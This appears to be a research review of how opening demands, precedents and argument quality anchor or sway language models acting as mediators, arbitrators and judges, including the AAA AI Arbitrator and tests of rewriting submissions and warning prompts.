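Sentencing is closer to mediation than haggling is, because the person who chooses the number gains nothing from it. In the shoplifting test from *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, the AI decision model Jev assigned probabilities to sentences of three to nine months instead of writing text, and the researchers took the probability-weighted average as its sentence. They collected 500 responses for each total of the two dice.

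The sentence averaged 6.25 months after a total of 3 and 6.55 months after a total of 9. The difference of 0.3 months gives an anchoring index of 0.05. In the experiment with human lawyers that inspired the test, the same two totals led to sentences that differed by 2.53 months, an index of 0.42.

The comparison may make Jev look more resistant than it is. Its confidence in its answers was low, averaging at most 18 percent. When a model spreads its probability across a fixed scale, its average tends to stay near the middle, here six months, so an anchor can shift it only slightly. A mediator naming a sum has no fixed scale to limit it in this way. Anchors also had an effect when they exceeded nine months, the longest sentence Jev could give. The average sentence rose to 6.81 months after a total of 12.

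Past decisions are more relevant to mediation than dice, since a developer might show an AI mediator how similar disputes ended, or a homeowner might attach three favourable cases to the submission. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how such cases affect yes-or-no decisions on refunds and claims. They wrote requests under paraphrased versions of nine real policies, such as those for Steam refunds and Apple's warranty, and kept 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. Before each decision, the model saw three past cases that copied the request with a few details changed.

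The researchers varied the facts of the past cases and their recorded decisions separately. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the new request. With no past cases, it did so 55.1 percent of the time.

| Decisions recorded for the past cases | Past cases with facts that support approval | Past cases with facts that support denial |
|---|---|---|
| All approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
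| All denied | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions from denied to approved raised the approval rate by an average of 41.7 percentage points. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When no decisions were shown, DeepSeek approved the new request 26.2 points less often if the past cases deserved approval than if they deserved denial. GPT-5.6 Luna showed both effects on the same requests, at 32.7 and 21.0 points respectively. Recorded decisions had the same effect on Claude Haiku 5.5 in tests on invented policies.

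The push toward denial from the facts of past cases may be a contrast effect, in which a borderline request looks weaker beside strong ones. The past cases could also have alerted the model to something the request really lacked. But three human annotators judged 40 of the requests, and the push was about as large on requests they would have approved (24.6 points) as on those they would have denied (23.3 points). The past cases therefore did more than correct overly generous decisions.

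If award amounts respond to cited cases the way approvals do, a homeowner with two leaking bathrooms would do better not to cite the most severe renovation disasters. Those cases might come with large awards, but they would also make the leaks look minor. The homeowner's best cases would combine slight damage with a generous award, which corresponds to the highest approval rate in the table, 73.6 percent. The contractor would do best to cite cases in which severe damage led to a very small award.

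The homeowner would also need closely matching past cases. When Yao and colleagues replaced the near-copies with past cases written for a different request under the same policy, the effect of recorded decisions fell from 42.7 points to 9.0. The contrast in the facts remained at 22.3 points.

Following a recorded decision is also more defensible than following a demand, because somebody apparently considered the earlier case before deciding it, and one purpose of keeping records is to treat similar cases alike. However, the prompt told DeepSeek to apply the written policy, and the recorded decisions influenced it even when they had been wrong for those past cases.

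### Arguments without figures

A real demand comes with reasons, and better reasons can sway a model even without a number. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured this effect in 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The human judges had disagreed in all of them, so both sides had a serious case. Four language models wrote arguments for each side. Models in 20 set-ups, including three of those four, then acted as judges. They read the facts and one argument from each side, written by different models, and named the winner.

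Each advocate argued both sides of every case, so each would have won about half the time if the judge had ignored the quality of the arguments. But the better advocate in a pair won about 58 to 70 percent of the time on average, depending on the judge, and between 63 and 91 percent in the most unequal pairings. The judges picked a winner rather than an amount, so they could not move an award towards a demand. A homeowner who uses a better model to write the submission could therefore do better with the same figures.

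Why the better arguments won is less clear. Advocates given a summary of the arguments from the real appeal beat the same model without the summary in all eight match-ups, but usually by a small margin, which suggests that legal content helped a little. Two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments agreed on only 100 of 180. Both ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the judges did, but neither ranked GPT-4o lowest, although the judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The judges may have been responding to qualities that the graduates did not value.

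To separate the effect of the number from that of the argument, a tester could write a strong and a weak version of the homeowner's submission and put each demand into both. If raising the demand from $200,000 to $500,000 adds $30,000 to the recommendation in both versions, the number has an effect of its own. If it adds $50,000 with the strong version and nothing with the weak one, a higher demand raises the recommendation only when a strong argument supports it.

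Experiments also need to control for the order of the parties. Swapping the order changed the winner in 11 to 18 percent of cases for the large commercial models and in up to 58 percent for the smallest. Some of this is ordinary variation between runs, but most models were considerably more consistent when they decided the same cases repeatedly without any arguments. The German law students, by contrast, gave almost the same sentences whichever side came first.

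Suttle and Lillis also tested one-sided persuasion. They let each model decide a case without arguments and then showed it an argument for the losing side. In a fresh prompt, this changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's decision in 11 to 18 percent of trials. When the prompt also contained the model's earlier decision, it did so in 55 to 66 percent. GPT-5.1 changed its decision less often when it could see its earlier answer. The T-shirt experiment used a different task but also found that Claude models changed their answers more readily than GPT models after a one-sided challenge. Letting only one party respond to a recommendation therefore looks risky with some models.

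### How close each experiment comes to mediation

The table sets out what each experiment measured and what separates it from a party's demand read by a neutral mediator.

| Study | Task | Anchor or influence | Models | Main effect | Distance from mediation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapetanovic and colleagues | Scoring texts from 0 to 5 | Random failing score from an earlier round | Eight, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lower scores in seven models, by up to 0.71 points | Apparently neutral source, capped scale and no extreme figures |
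| Cohen and Hage-Youssef | Pricing a T-shirt | Suggested price from $10 to $1,000 | Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini | Prices up by as much as 10% and 31%, with less movement at absurd figures | Adviser to one client, with no opposing figure |
| Takenami and colleagues | Haggling over a sale | High opening price | GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3, o1 | Price up by 27% to 44% of the gap between targets | The reader is a party and wants a deal |
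| Chen and colleagues | Simulated mediation | One party's competitive attitude | DeepSeek-V3 | Agreement down from 82% to 29% | Closest setting, but no varied demand and no sums among the main results |
| *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* | Sentencing a shoplifter | Total of two dice | Jev | 0.30 months more after a 9 than after a 3 | Irrelevant number, fixed scale and no parties |
| Yao and colleagues | Approving refunds and claims | Decisions recorded for past cases | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Approval up by 31 to 54 percentage points | Yes-or-no answers, and the influence comes from earlier decisions |
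| Suttle and Lillis | Choosing the winner of an appeal | Quality of the argument | 20 set-ups | Better advocate wins about 58% to 70% of the time | Two parties and a neutral reader, but no sums |

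## AI mediators and arbitrators used on real disputes

The best-documented system that reads real disputes is the AI Arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association (AAA). It became available on 3 November 2025 for construction cases with two parties and no live witnesses, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The AAA now offers it for commercial cases too.

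### The AAA's AI Arbitrator, step by step

AAA built the system with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm, using more than 1,500 of its own past construction awards. It then ran over 1,000 simulated cases based on completed disputes, with arbitrators, lawyers and law students playing the parties and the neutrals, according to LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025).

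The past awards may already reflect anchoring, because the arbitrators who wrote them had presumably read the claimants' demands. A model trained to imitate those awards will match them more closely if it uses the demand as a clue, whether the demand reflected the loss or only swayed the arbitrator.

The table shows what happens to the homeowner's $500,000 at each step of the process. The steps come from the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its description of the workflow. The last column is partly inference, because AAA does not publish the model's drafts.

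| Step | What happens | Where the $500,000 goes |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | The homeowner outlines the dispute and states the damages requested | Onto the filing form |
| Submissions | Each side sends its arguments, evidence and legal authority | To the model, if the homeowner's submission includes it |
| Summaries | The model summarizes the claims and evidence, and the parties comment | Into the summary of the homeowner's claim |
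| Key issues | The model analyses the main issues, and the arbitrator gives feedback | Probably into the question of how much the contractor owes |
| Draft award | The model drafts a decision with brief reasons, which may include damages | Probably into the draft, as the sum to grant, reduce or refuse |
| Final award | The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs the award | Before the arbitrator, beside a draft it may have influenced |

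The claimant has to name an amount or some other remedy at the start, but the respondent has to do so only when filing a counterclaim. The contractor could therefore answer the $500,000 demand without giving a figure, which would leave a single anchor in the file. The claimant pays a flat $2,500 to file, so a larger demand costs nothing extra. Under the rules, the model and the arbitrator consider only what the parties include in their submissions, so a number on the filing form need not reach either of them. But a homeowner who wants $500,000 will almost certainly repeat the figure in a submission.

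Bridget Mary McCormack, AAA's president, told LawNext that parties can correct the summaries until they are satisfied that the system understands their case. This makes the summaries more accurate, but it also keeps the demand in them. If a summary left out the $500,000, the homeowner would ask for it back, and the contractor would have little reason to object, since the homeowner did demand that amount. But if the high demand led the model to describe the damage as worse, as selective accessibility predicts, the contractor could challenge the description and might get it corrected.

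The parties never see the analysis of key issues or the draft award, so only the arbitrator can notice if the demand inflates the sum at either step. Once the arbitrator has issued the award, the parties can ask for clerical and calculation errors to be corrected, but not for the decision to be reconsidered.

Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns that arbitrators may show automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's conclusions even when they are wrong. A contributor to the American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator* expects them to be extra vigilant instead. Vigilance works best against errors visible on the page, such as an invoice that doesn't exist. If the AI writes a well-argued draft for $130,000 after a $500,000 demand, the arbitrator can't see that a $200,000 demand in the same file would have produced a draft for $100,000. The arbitrator has also read the $500,000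 demand, so any anchoring in the human review would probably push the award in the same direction as anchoring in the draft. LawNext reports that arbitrators' edits feed back into the system, so the system could come to treat an inflated draft as a good one if the arbitrator leaves it unedited.

At launch, the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* described the system as not yet suitable for complex or subjective cases. Leaving out such cases limits anchoring, because a demand can shift the model's estimate less when invoices document most of the loss than in a commercial claim for lost profits.

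AAA advertises savings in time and cost, with cases finishing 20 to 25 percent faster and costing 35 to 45 percent less. A system could achieve both and still let a higher demand raise the award. AAA also says it evaluates the system for reliability and potential bias, and that evaluation could easily include a test with altered demands.

Outsiders may be able to run a rough version of this test themselves. In March, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced the Resolution Simulator, which applies the AI Arbitrator's reasoning and analysis to a single party's submissions and returns a simulated decision. The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* describes it as a separate tool for planning and settlement preparation, whose decisions are not binding. A researcher, or the homeowner before filing, could submit the same documents with demands of $150,000, $300,000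 and $500,000 and compare the simulated awards. The results might not match a real case exactly, because there the model also reads the other side's reply.

### Twelve proposals close to the real settlements

Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?*, a post on the Kluwer Mediation Blog, describes an informal test of a language model on twelve anonymized disputes that had settled. The writer, who was developing an experimental service called Claudius ADR, used a series of prompts to have the model summarize each dispute, list the possible outcomes at trial, estimate the probability of each, and calculate the expected value, which is the sum of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The model then suggested a settlement. In all twelve disputes, its figure was within 10 percent of the sum the parties had agreed.

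The writer does not say whether the files contained the parties' demands or offers, and does not mention removing any figures. The model had no access to the final settlements, but it could still have seen earlier figures. The parties had negotiated for months, and mediation documents would normally include at least the sum claimed.

If the files included recent offers, close agreement would be easy. Suppose the homeowner has come down to $150,000 and the contractor has gone up to $120,000. The midpoint is $135,000, which is within 10 percent of any settlement between about $123,000 and $150,000. A program that averaged the two offers and ignored the evidence would pass the test in nearly every such case.

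A model's proposals could closely match real settlements because the opening demand anchored both the model and the parties. Suppose the evidence supports $90,000, but a demand for $500,000 raised the parties' settlement to $130,000. A model anchored to the same degree would also propose $130,000 and appear perfectly accurate, while a model that proposed $90,000 would appear to be off by 31 percent.

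Whether this is a fault depends on the proposal's purpose. A mediator trying to predict a sum that both parties will accept should account for how the demand has affected them. But if the mediator is meant to tell them what the evidence supports, a proposal that matches the settlement repeats the distortion the demand caused.

Calculating an expected value doesn't prevent anchoring either, because the model can include the demand among the possible outcomes. Suppose it gives the homeowner a 50 percent chance of winning $70,000, a 40 percent chance of winning $120,000 and a 10 percent chance of winning in full. If it values a full win at the surveyor's $160,000, the expected value is $99,000. If it uses the $500,000 demand instead, the expected value is $133,000, and each extra $1,000 of demand adds another $100. The arithmetic is correct in both cases and the probabilities look cautious,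 but a reader can still find the error because the list of outcomes shows $500,000 as a possible award.

Twelve matches out of twelve are unlikely to be luck, but the writer got them after refining the prompts and mentions no separate disputes for the final test. If the writer refined the prompts on the same twelve disputes, the prompts may match those settlements better than they would match new ones.

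The model's figures could also agree with the settlements because it valued the evidence soundly, since settlements partly reflect the evidence. The writer could test this by doubling the sum claimed in each file and running the prompts again. If the model was valuing the evidence, its twelve figures would stay nearly the same. A blind evaluation, using files without any demands or offers, would show how accurate the model is without them.

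### Different models, different winners

The Lemon test used many more disputes, but the models chose a winner instead of a sum. Lemon is a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange that sends some customer complaints, such as those about unauthorized withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges, to Kleros, an online service that uses randomly selected members of the public as jurors. In Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, three people from Kleros describe giving 99 of these cases to language models, with the same instructions and decision rules the human jurors had received.

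ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 cases. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14, which was closer to the human jurors' record. The Kleros team then ran the same cases through a newer version, Claude Opus 4.8, which agreed with the older one on 88 of them. Of the other 11 rulings, ten switched from the customer to the company and one switched the other way. The newer version held customers more strictly to proving their case. For example, one customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022. The older version found a strong case of fraud, but the newer one found that the customer still had to prove the claim even though the company's defence was weak.

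The team does not report varying the sums that customers claimed, so the test can't show whether a larger claim changes the verdict. Claims of this kind also leave little room for extreme demands. The customer with the disputed charge wanted the $60 back, and a bank record establishes that amount, so the figure is closer to evidence than to a demand. The team has published its data, so someone else could add a demand for $6,000 in compensation to each file and see whether the customer wins more or less often.

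If a new version of the same model can change one verdict in nine, a measurement of how far demands anchor its recommendations may not hold for the next version.

The Kleros team suggests replacing the single model with a panel of several. This would help with biases that differ between models, such as ChatGPT's greater tendency to favour the company, but it would not remove biases the models share. In the T-shirt experiment, both models raised their prices after a moderately high suggestion, so their average rose too.

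### Mediators in staged disputes

James Hale, Jonathan Gratch and their colleagues have used role-play instead of real cases to study how AI mediators handle a conversation. In their scenario, a buyer believes that an online seller sent the wrong basketball jersey and wants a refund. The seller refuses, and each has posted a bad review of the other.

In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues first had GPT-4 read 1,782 recorded disputes between people and rate, after each exchange, how much the dispute needed a mediator. Its average rating was 5.5 out of 10 for disputes that ended without agreement and 3.2 for those that settled. When 106 people compared a message from the model with one from a novice human mediator, 71 preferred the model's. In a second study, novices mediated 98 live disputes, and GPT-4o later marked where it would have stepped in. In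 the half of disputes where the mediator's timing was closest to the model's, 11 percent ended without agreement, compared with 29 percent of the rest. The model did not speak to the parties in either study.

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, put an AI mediator into live conversations. The 164 sellers were people, but GPT-4o played every buyer. Each pair had a mediator based on GPT-5, a novice human mediator, or no mediator.

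The AI mediator proposed specific trades. In one dispute, it offered a choice between a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and a partial refund if the buyer kept it, with both sides updating their reviews. In another, one option combined an apology from the buyer, a change to the seller's review and a 20 percent store credit. The AI mediator suggested such trades at 38 percent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators. Fewer disputes ended without agreement under the AI mediator (47 percent) than under human mediators (58 percent) or with no mediator (54 percent), but these differences could be due to chance.

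The proposals reveal little about anchoring because the buyer had no sum to inflate. The only options were no refund, a partial refund or a full refund, so the buyer could not demand more than a full refund. The mediator could also see how much each side valued each issue, so it had less need to infer this from their demands. Its instructions listed unreasonable demands as a reason to step in, but a mediator, like a juror, could object to a demand and still move towards it.

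Because the buyer is artificial, the study is weaker evidence about disputes between people. But a researcher could easily test anchoring with live sellers by scripting the buyer to ask for $50, $200 or $1,000 in compensation and changing nothing else.

### What an operator would need to publish

Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses a Canadian decision that set aside an arbitration award for over-reliance on AI, and raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance in an award without glaring mistakes. Anchoring is even harder to detect, because an inflated award can cite real documents and give sensible reasons.

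To test whether an opening demand affects the award, an operator would have to keep each file exactly as the model received it, then run it again with only the demand changed. It should also include a copy with no demand and run each copy many times. Publishing each demand beside the final award would not be enough, because claimants with larger losses tend to ask for more. The operator should publish the model's version and the instructions it received along with the results.

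AAA's rules commit it to keeping case matters confidential, but it could publish ratios instead of sums. If the median draft for the renovation file rose from $100,000 to $130,000 when the demand rose from $200,000 to $500,000, AAA would need to report only that multiplying the demand by 2.5 multiplied the draft by 1.3. Outsiders could calculate the logarithmic index from those two numbers without learning anything about the house. A third ratio, of the demand to total documented losses, would let them see whether extreme demands have more or less effect than moderate ones.

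Rerunning the model would test only the draft. To test whether human review removes the effect, the operator would also have to give arbitrators versions of one simulated case with different demands, each with the model's draft for that version, and compare the awards they sign. If the signed awards differ as much as the drafts do, the review isn't correcting the anchoring. Comparing these awards with those of arbitrators who saw the demands but no drafts would show how much of the difference comes from the model. AAA could adapt the simulated cases it used before launch.

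## Why rewriting a submission leaves its figures in place

If tests showed that demands influence an AI mediator's recommendations, the mildest remedy would be to have another model restate each submission in neutral language before the mediator reads it. *LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) describes an early system that rewrites hostile messages on an experimental platform where two parties negotiate by chat. When a message contains an insult, GPT-4 suggests a politer version, which the sender can accept, edit or reject in favour of the original. GPT-4's instructions are to "maintain the content, but make it less confrontational".

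In one of their examples, the sender complains that a friend has not repaid a loan of 1,000 US dollars. GPT-4's version drops the insult and keeps the 1,000 dollars. It should, because a request for repayment is of little use without the amount. But the same fidelity makes rewriting a poor remedy for anchoring:

1. A faithful rewrite keeps everything the original asserts.
2. A demand asserts that a party wants a particular sum.
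3. A faithful rewrite therefore still states that sum.
4. If the sum is what pulls the model's recommendation, the rewritten submission will pull it too.

The argument could fail in practice if rewriters don't convey the submission faithfully, if they can report a demand without its sum, or if something other than the sum influences the mediator.

Rewriters sometimes change a submission's meaning. The sender in the loan example had declared the friendship over, but in GPT-4's version they appeal to the other person "as friends". In another example, the sender writes that they told a neighbour about an overhanging tree on 3 April. In GPT-4's version, they noticed the tree on that date, and only a vague phrase suggests that they raised the problem. That change could matter a lot if the dispute depended on whether the neighbour had any warning. Both rewrites still kept the sum of money and the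 dates. These are two examples from an old model, but they show that an unfaithful rewriter can damage the evidence while leaving the anchor in place.

A rewriter could avoid the sum by saying that the claimant wants "substantial compensation", but this removes the figure instead of restating it, so the mediator no longer learns how much the claimant asked for. The rewriter could also express the sum indirectly, for example as six and a half times the repair bill, but the mediator could recover it by multiplying.

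### One submission in four versions

Suppose a bakery sends the mediator this submission:

> We want $400,000 for this disgrace, and we won't take a cent less than $400,000. Their fitter left a valve open and flooded our bakery. We paid $62,000 for new ovens (invoice attached), lost our Christmas trade, and two wholesale customers never came back. Award us $400,000.

A neutral paraphrase goes through it sentence by sentence:

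> The claimant seeks $400,000 and would not accept less than $400,000. The respondent's fitter left a valve open, which flooded the claimant's bakery. The claimant paid $62,000 for new ovens (invoice attached), lost its Christmas trade, and permanently lost two wholesale customers. It asks the mediator to recommend $400,000.

A summary keeps what seems most important:

> The respondent's fitter flooded the claimant's bakery. The claimant paid $62,000 for new ovens and seeks $400,000.

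Extraction into fixed fields turns the submission into a form:

> Cause: valve left open by fitter. Documented loss: $62,000. Amount sought: $400,000.

The last version removes the demand and changes as little else as possible:

> We want compensation for this disgrace. Their fitter left a valve open and flooded our bakery. We paid $62,000 for new ovens (invoice attached), lost our Christmas trade, and two wholesale customers never came back.

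| Feature of the original | Paraphrase | Summary | Fixed fields | Demand removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry tone | Gone | Gone | Gone | Kept |
| Repetition of the demand | Three times | Once | Once | None |
| Position of the demand | First and last | Last | In its own field | None |
| Lost trade and customers as reasons | Kept | Gone | Gone | Kept |
| The $400,000 demand | Kept | Kept | Kept | Gone |
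| The $62,000 invoice | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

The three versions that calm the bakery's language all keep the $400,000. The only version without it is still angry.

The summary may even strengthen the anchor, because it keeps the sum but drops the reasons. The mediator then can't see how weak those reasons are. From the original, the mediator can work out that, on top of the invoice, the bakery wants $338,000 for losing one Christmas's trade and two customers, and can ask what the bakery earned the previous December.

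*Negotiation as a Form of Persuasion*, by Maaravi, Ganzach and Pazy, reports four experiments on first offers by human negotiators. When the other side could easily think of counterarguments, negotiators who gave no reasons for their offer did better than those who gave some. The researchers' explanation is that a stated reason prompts the other side to look for objections, which leads to a less favourable counteroffer.

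An AI mediator has less motive to look for objections than someone who is paying, so the effect might be weaker. Good reasons also help a claimant. Suttle and Lillis found that better-argued appeals won more often. If the bakery had accounts proving $338,000 in lost profits, a summary that left them out would hurt its case. But the evidence can't support an extreme demand, so the claimants who exaggerate most lose the least when a summary drops their reasons. A developer could reduce this risk by requiring the summary to give the party's reasons beside every demand, or to note that the party gave none.

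One small result supports extracting submissions into fields. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* tested a similar step, an instruction to restate every number before answering. Anchoring fell in five of the seven models, though the average reductions on individual questions ranged only from 0.004 to 0.036. Those models still had the original question in their input, so the result may not apply to a mediator that reads only the form.

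### Does the wording add to the pull?

Rewriting could still help if much of a demand's influence came from the words around it, but the evidence from models is mixed. When Jhang described the same numbers as coming from a random generator or a reliable source, the models did not respond uniformly to the change.

Mock jurors respond to what a number represents. *From Meaning to Money* (Hans, Helm and Reyna, 2018) describes an experiment by Reyna and colleagues (2015) in which people set an award for pain and suffering after a road accident. The jury foreman mentioned a dollar figure, either as a typical income or as the cost of renovating the courtroom. Income is the more meaningful reference because it gives jurors a sense of what counts as a lot of money. The income figures drove the awards, and those awards varied less from person to person. The foreman also described the figure as comparatively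 large or small, but this changed the awards only when the figure was the renovation cost.

Hans and colleagues then tested larger differences on 154 students. The figure was either $50,000 or $1.5 million, and the students first said whether the award should be above or below it.

| What the figure represented | Mean award after $50,000 | Mean award after $1.5 million | Logarithmic anchoring index |
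|---|---|---|---|
| Courtroom renovations | $80,117 | $350,567 | 0.43 |
| Median income (annual or lifetime) | $78,483 | $552,433 | 0.57 |

The renovation cost has nothing to do with anyone's pain, yet on these averages it had about three quarters of the income figure's effect. A few very large awards make the averages unreliable. The difference between the two kinds of figure was significant only after the researchers controlled for how the students saw the case and for individual differences such as skill with numbers. With those controls, the renovation cost no longer had a significant effect.

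None of this helps a faithful rewriter much. The rewriter has to keep the fact that a figure is an income, a renovation cost or a party's demand, because that is part of what the text asserts. The rewriter can change only the tone, the repetition, the position and small touches such as "a mere $400,000". The foreman's remarks about size were a touch of this kind, and they made no difference when the figure already meant something to the jurors, as the bakery's demand does to a mediator.

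No published experiment appears to have tested whether paraphrasing a text weakens a numeric anchor in a language model. The closest is Shalankin's *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026), which superimposed numbers on street photographs and asked models to rate each picture's visual appeal from 0 to 10. It gave three small models the numbers in four wordings: "Rate this image as 8/10", "Score: 8/10", "Another person rated this 8/10" and "8/10" alone. Some runs used other numbers in place of the 8.

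All four wordings produced anchoring, though the number alone had no significant effect on one of the three models, Gemma-4-E4B. The "Score" label had the strongest effect, and with an 8 it made one model copy the number. The report of another person's rating was generally the weakest. If the same holds for text, the bakery's form should label the $400,000 "Amount sought" rather than "Claim value", which would present the demand as a fact about the dispute.

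However, these wordings differ in meaning, since one describes somebody's opinion and another reads like an order. When a larger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, was shown the order-like wording with the number 2, 4, 6 or 8, it gave every photograph exactly that number. It may have been following an instruction instead of anchoring. The bakery's "Award us $400,000" is also an order, and the paraphrase turns it into a report of what the bakery wants. If a demand influences a model partly because the model tends to follow instructions, that change could reduce the influence even though the sum stays in the text.

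A single comparison between an original and its paraphrase would not show whether paraphrasing reduces anchoring. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an anchoring test, varying the model, the system prompt, the question, the distance of the anchor, how the prompt presented it and the treatment of outliers. The anchoring index ranged from below 0 to above 1. A developer who tried enough paraphrases could therefore find one that seemed to work. Vaccaro proposes that researchers publish their prompts, models and analysis plan before collecting any data.

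The test must also vary the demand in both the original and the rewritten text. Suppose the mediator gives these recommendations for the bakery:

| Demand | Original submission | Rewritten submission |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $110,000 | $100,000 |
| $400,000 | $140,000 | $130,000 |

Rewriting lowers both recommendations by $10,000, perhaps because the angry language made the flood sound worse. But the index is 0.15 in each column, so the bakery still gains as much by doubling its demand. A developer who tested only the $400,000 demand would see the recommendation fall and might wrongly conclude that rewriting had reduced the anchoring.

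### Rounding and converting the figure

A rewriter can also change how a figure looks with little or no change to its value. Experiments on people suggest that such changes affect how they respond to the figure.

Mason, Lee and colleagues, in *Precise offers are potent anchors*, compared round opening offers with precise ones of nearly the same size. In one experiment, 247 people imagined selling a textbook to a student who offered $20, $19.85 or $20.15. Their counteroffers were on average $10.56 away from the round offer and $7.79 away from the precise ones. The researchers found that people assume someone who names a precise figure knows more about what the item is worth.

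The advantage was less clear when pairs of people negotiated over a car. Sellers' counteroffers were on average $3,197 away from a precise opening offer and $4,235 away from a round one, and final prices were also closer to the precise offers. But buyers who had to name a precise figure opened about $600 higher, and final prices did not differ significantly. Negotiators' experience may also matter. Program on Negotiation's *When Forming First Offers, Take Precision into Account* notes that almost all of the 49 studies favouring precise offers used amateur negotiators. Later experiments found that very precise offers could backfire with experts, who took them as a sign of incompetence.

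If the bakery had asked for $403,750 and the paraphrase said "about $400,000", the demand would look less carefully calculated. That might be fair if the bakery had made up the exact figure to seem well informed, but unfair if it had added up its losses. A language model could have learned from human writing to associate precision with knowledge, though none of these experiments tested a language model.

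Converting a sum into a rate, or a rate into a sum, can have a larger effect. McAuliff and Bornstein gave 180 people eligible for jury service a case in which a driver injured a pedestrian, who took two years to recover. According to Plaintiff Magazine's *The psychology of asking a jury for a damage award* (2013), the plaintiff's lawyer asked for $175,000, $10 an hour, $240 a day or $7,300 a month, or named no figure. Over two years, all four requests come to about $175,000. The lump sum and the hourly rate produced the largest awards, while the monthly rate produced awards no larger than naming no figure.

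In a follow-up, 73 percent of people picked $7,300 a month as the request that would produce the largest total, and nobody picked $10 an hour. Most said they looked at the dollar amount more than the unit of time. Plaintiff Magazine suggests that jurors rejected the monthly figure because it seemed excessive. Some jurors may instead have skipped the multiplication and treated $7,300 as a low anchor for the whole award, which they could hardly do with $10. A model is less likely to skip the multiplication, so it may not show the same pattern.

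In Campbell, Chao and Robertson's study, a daily-rate demand did not raise awards. They also surveyed 51 US jurisdictions and found that these differ widely in whether they let lawyers ask for a lump sum or a rate, so the law doesn't treat the two as interchangeable either.

In a small pilot by Jhang, irrelevant anchors affected GPT-4o-mini less when it answered on a different scale. The gap between its answers after high and low anchors fell from 3.3 percentage points on a scale of 0 to 100 to 0.9 points on a scale of 0 to 13. The pilot used only four problems in each condition, so this is at most weak evidence that units affect anchoring in models.

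A rewriter should copy each figure with the digits, unit and period that the party used. If a claimant asks for $7,300 a month for two years, a rewriter trying to help might add the total, $175,200, but the mediator would then see a lump sum that the claimant never named.

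## Telling a model to ignore figures, and withholding them

A rewritten submission still contains the demand. An operator who wants the demand to have no influence can tell the model to ignore it, or can remove it before the model reads the file. Telling the model is easier, because it adds a sentence to the prompt and leaves the file unchanged. But similar instructions have worked poorly on people. Judges still moved towards a settlement demand that the law required them to disregard. Researchers have tested instructions telling language models to ignore earlier scores, expert forecasts and personal details, but not yet a party's demand.

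### Warnings and other prompts

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the influence of an earlier score. GPT-4.1 graded the summary about relativity either on its own or with a note giving an attempt number and a prior score of 1, 2, 3 or 3.9. One version of the prompt warned the model to disregard this information, which "MUST NOT influence your judgment". Another told the model to analyse each criterion separately before scoring. They ran each combination 100 times.

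| Prompt | Average score without the note | Average score with the note | Change | Effect of each extra point on the prior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | +0.27 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | +0.51 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.01 |

The warning left the overall shift about the same size, and step-by-step analysis increased it by almost half. But with the warning, the size of the prior score no longer mattered, so a 1 lowered the new score as much as a 3.9 did.

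If a warning had the same effect on demands, the homeowner would have no incentive to ask for $500,000 instead of $200,000. But the recommendation could still be wrong by the same amount in both cases, and only a version of the file with no demand would reveal the error.

The warning also raised GPT-4.1's score by about a quarter of a point when there was no note to disregard. Extra wording can change a judgment for reasons unrelated to the anchor, so a fair comparison needs the warning in the version without a demand too.

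Warnings worked better on the company's labelled messages. On the 219 that the old classifier had got right, made-up wrong labels lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3 to 68.5 percent under the plain prompt. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4 percent with or without the label. Seven of the 163 correct answers still changed to the wrong label, but enough other answers became correct to offset them. On the 222 messages that the classifier had got wrong, the wrong label still lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points with the warning, compared with 10 without it.

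The warning may have worked better here because the model can check a label against the company's rules, while a summary contains nothing that determines whether it deserves a 4.0 or a 4.5. Compensation for distress is more like the score. But both tests used a single model, and the scores came from a single text.

Lou and Sun, in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested an instruction to ignore the anchor on twelve questions that came with a forecast from a named person. They told GPT-4 and GPT-4o that the hint contained an expert's answer and asked them to "please ignore it when you are answering the question". Without the instruction, the gap between GPT-4's answers after the high and low forecasts averaged 88 percent of the gap between the forecasts. With it, the average was 89 percent. For GPT-4o, the average rose from 78 to 88 percent. The models were failing to follow the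 instruction, whether or not the forecasts were worth using. Asking the models to reason step by step, to state general principles first or to review their own answers didn't solve the problem either.

Lou and Sun had more success when they gave GPT-4 the high and low forecasts together. On eight of the twelve questions, its answer was then almost exactly the one it had given without any forecast. In all eight, that original answer lay between the answers it gave when shown each forecast separately. The remedy failed on the other four questions, where the original answer did not lie between those two.

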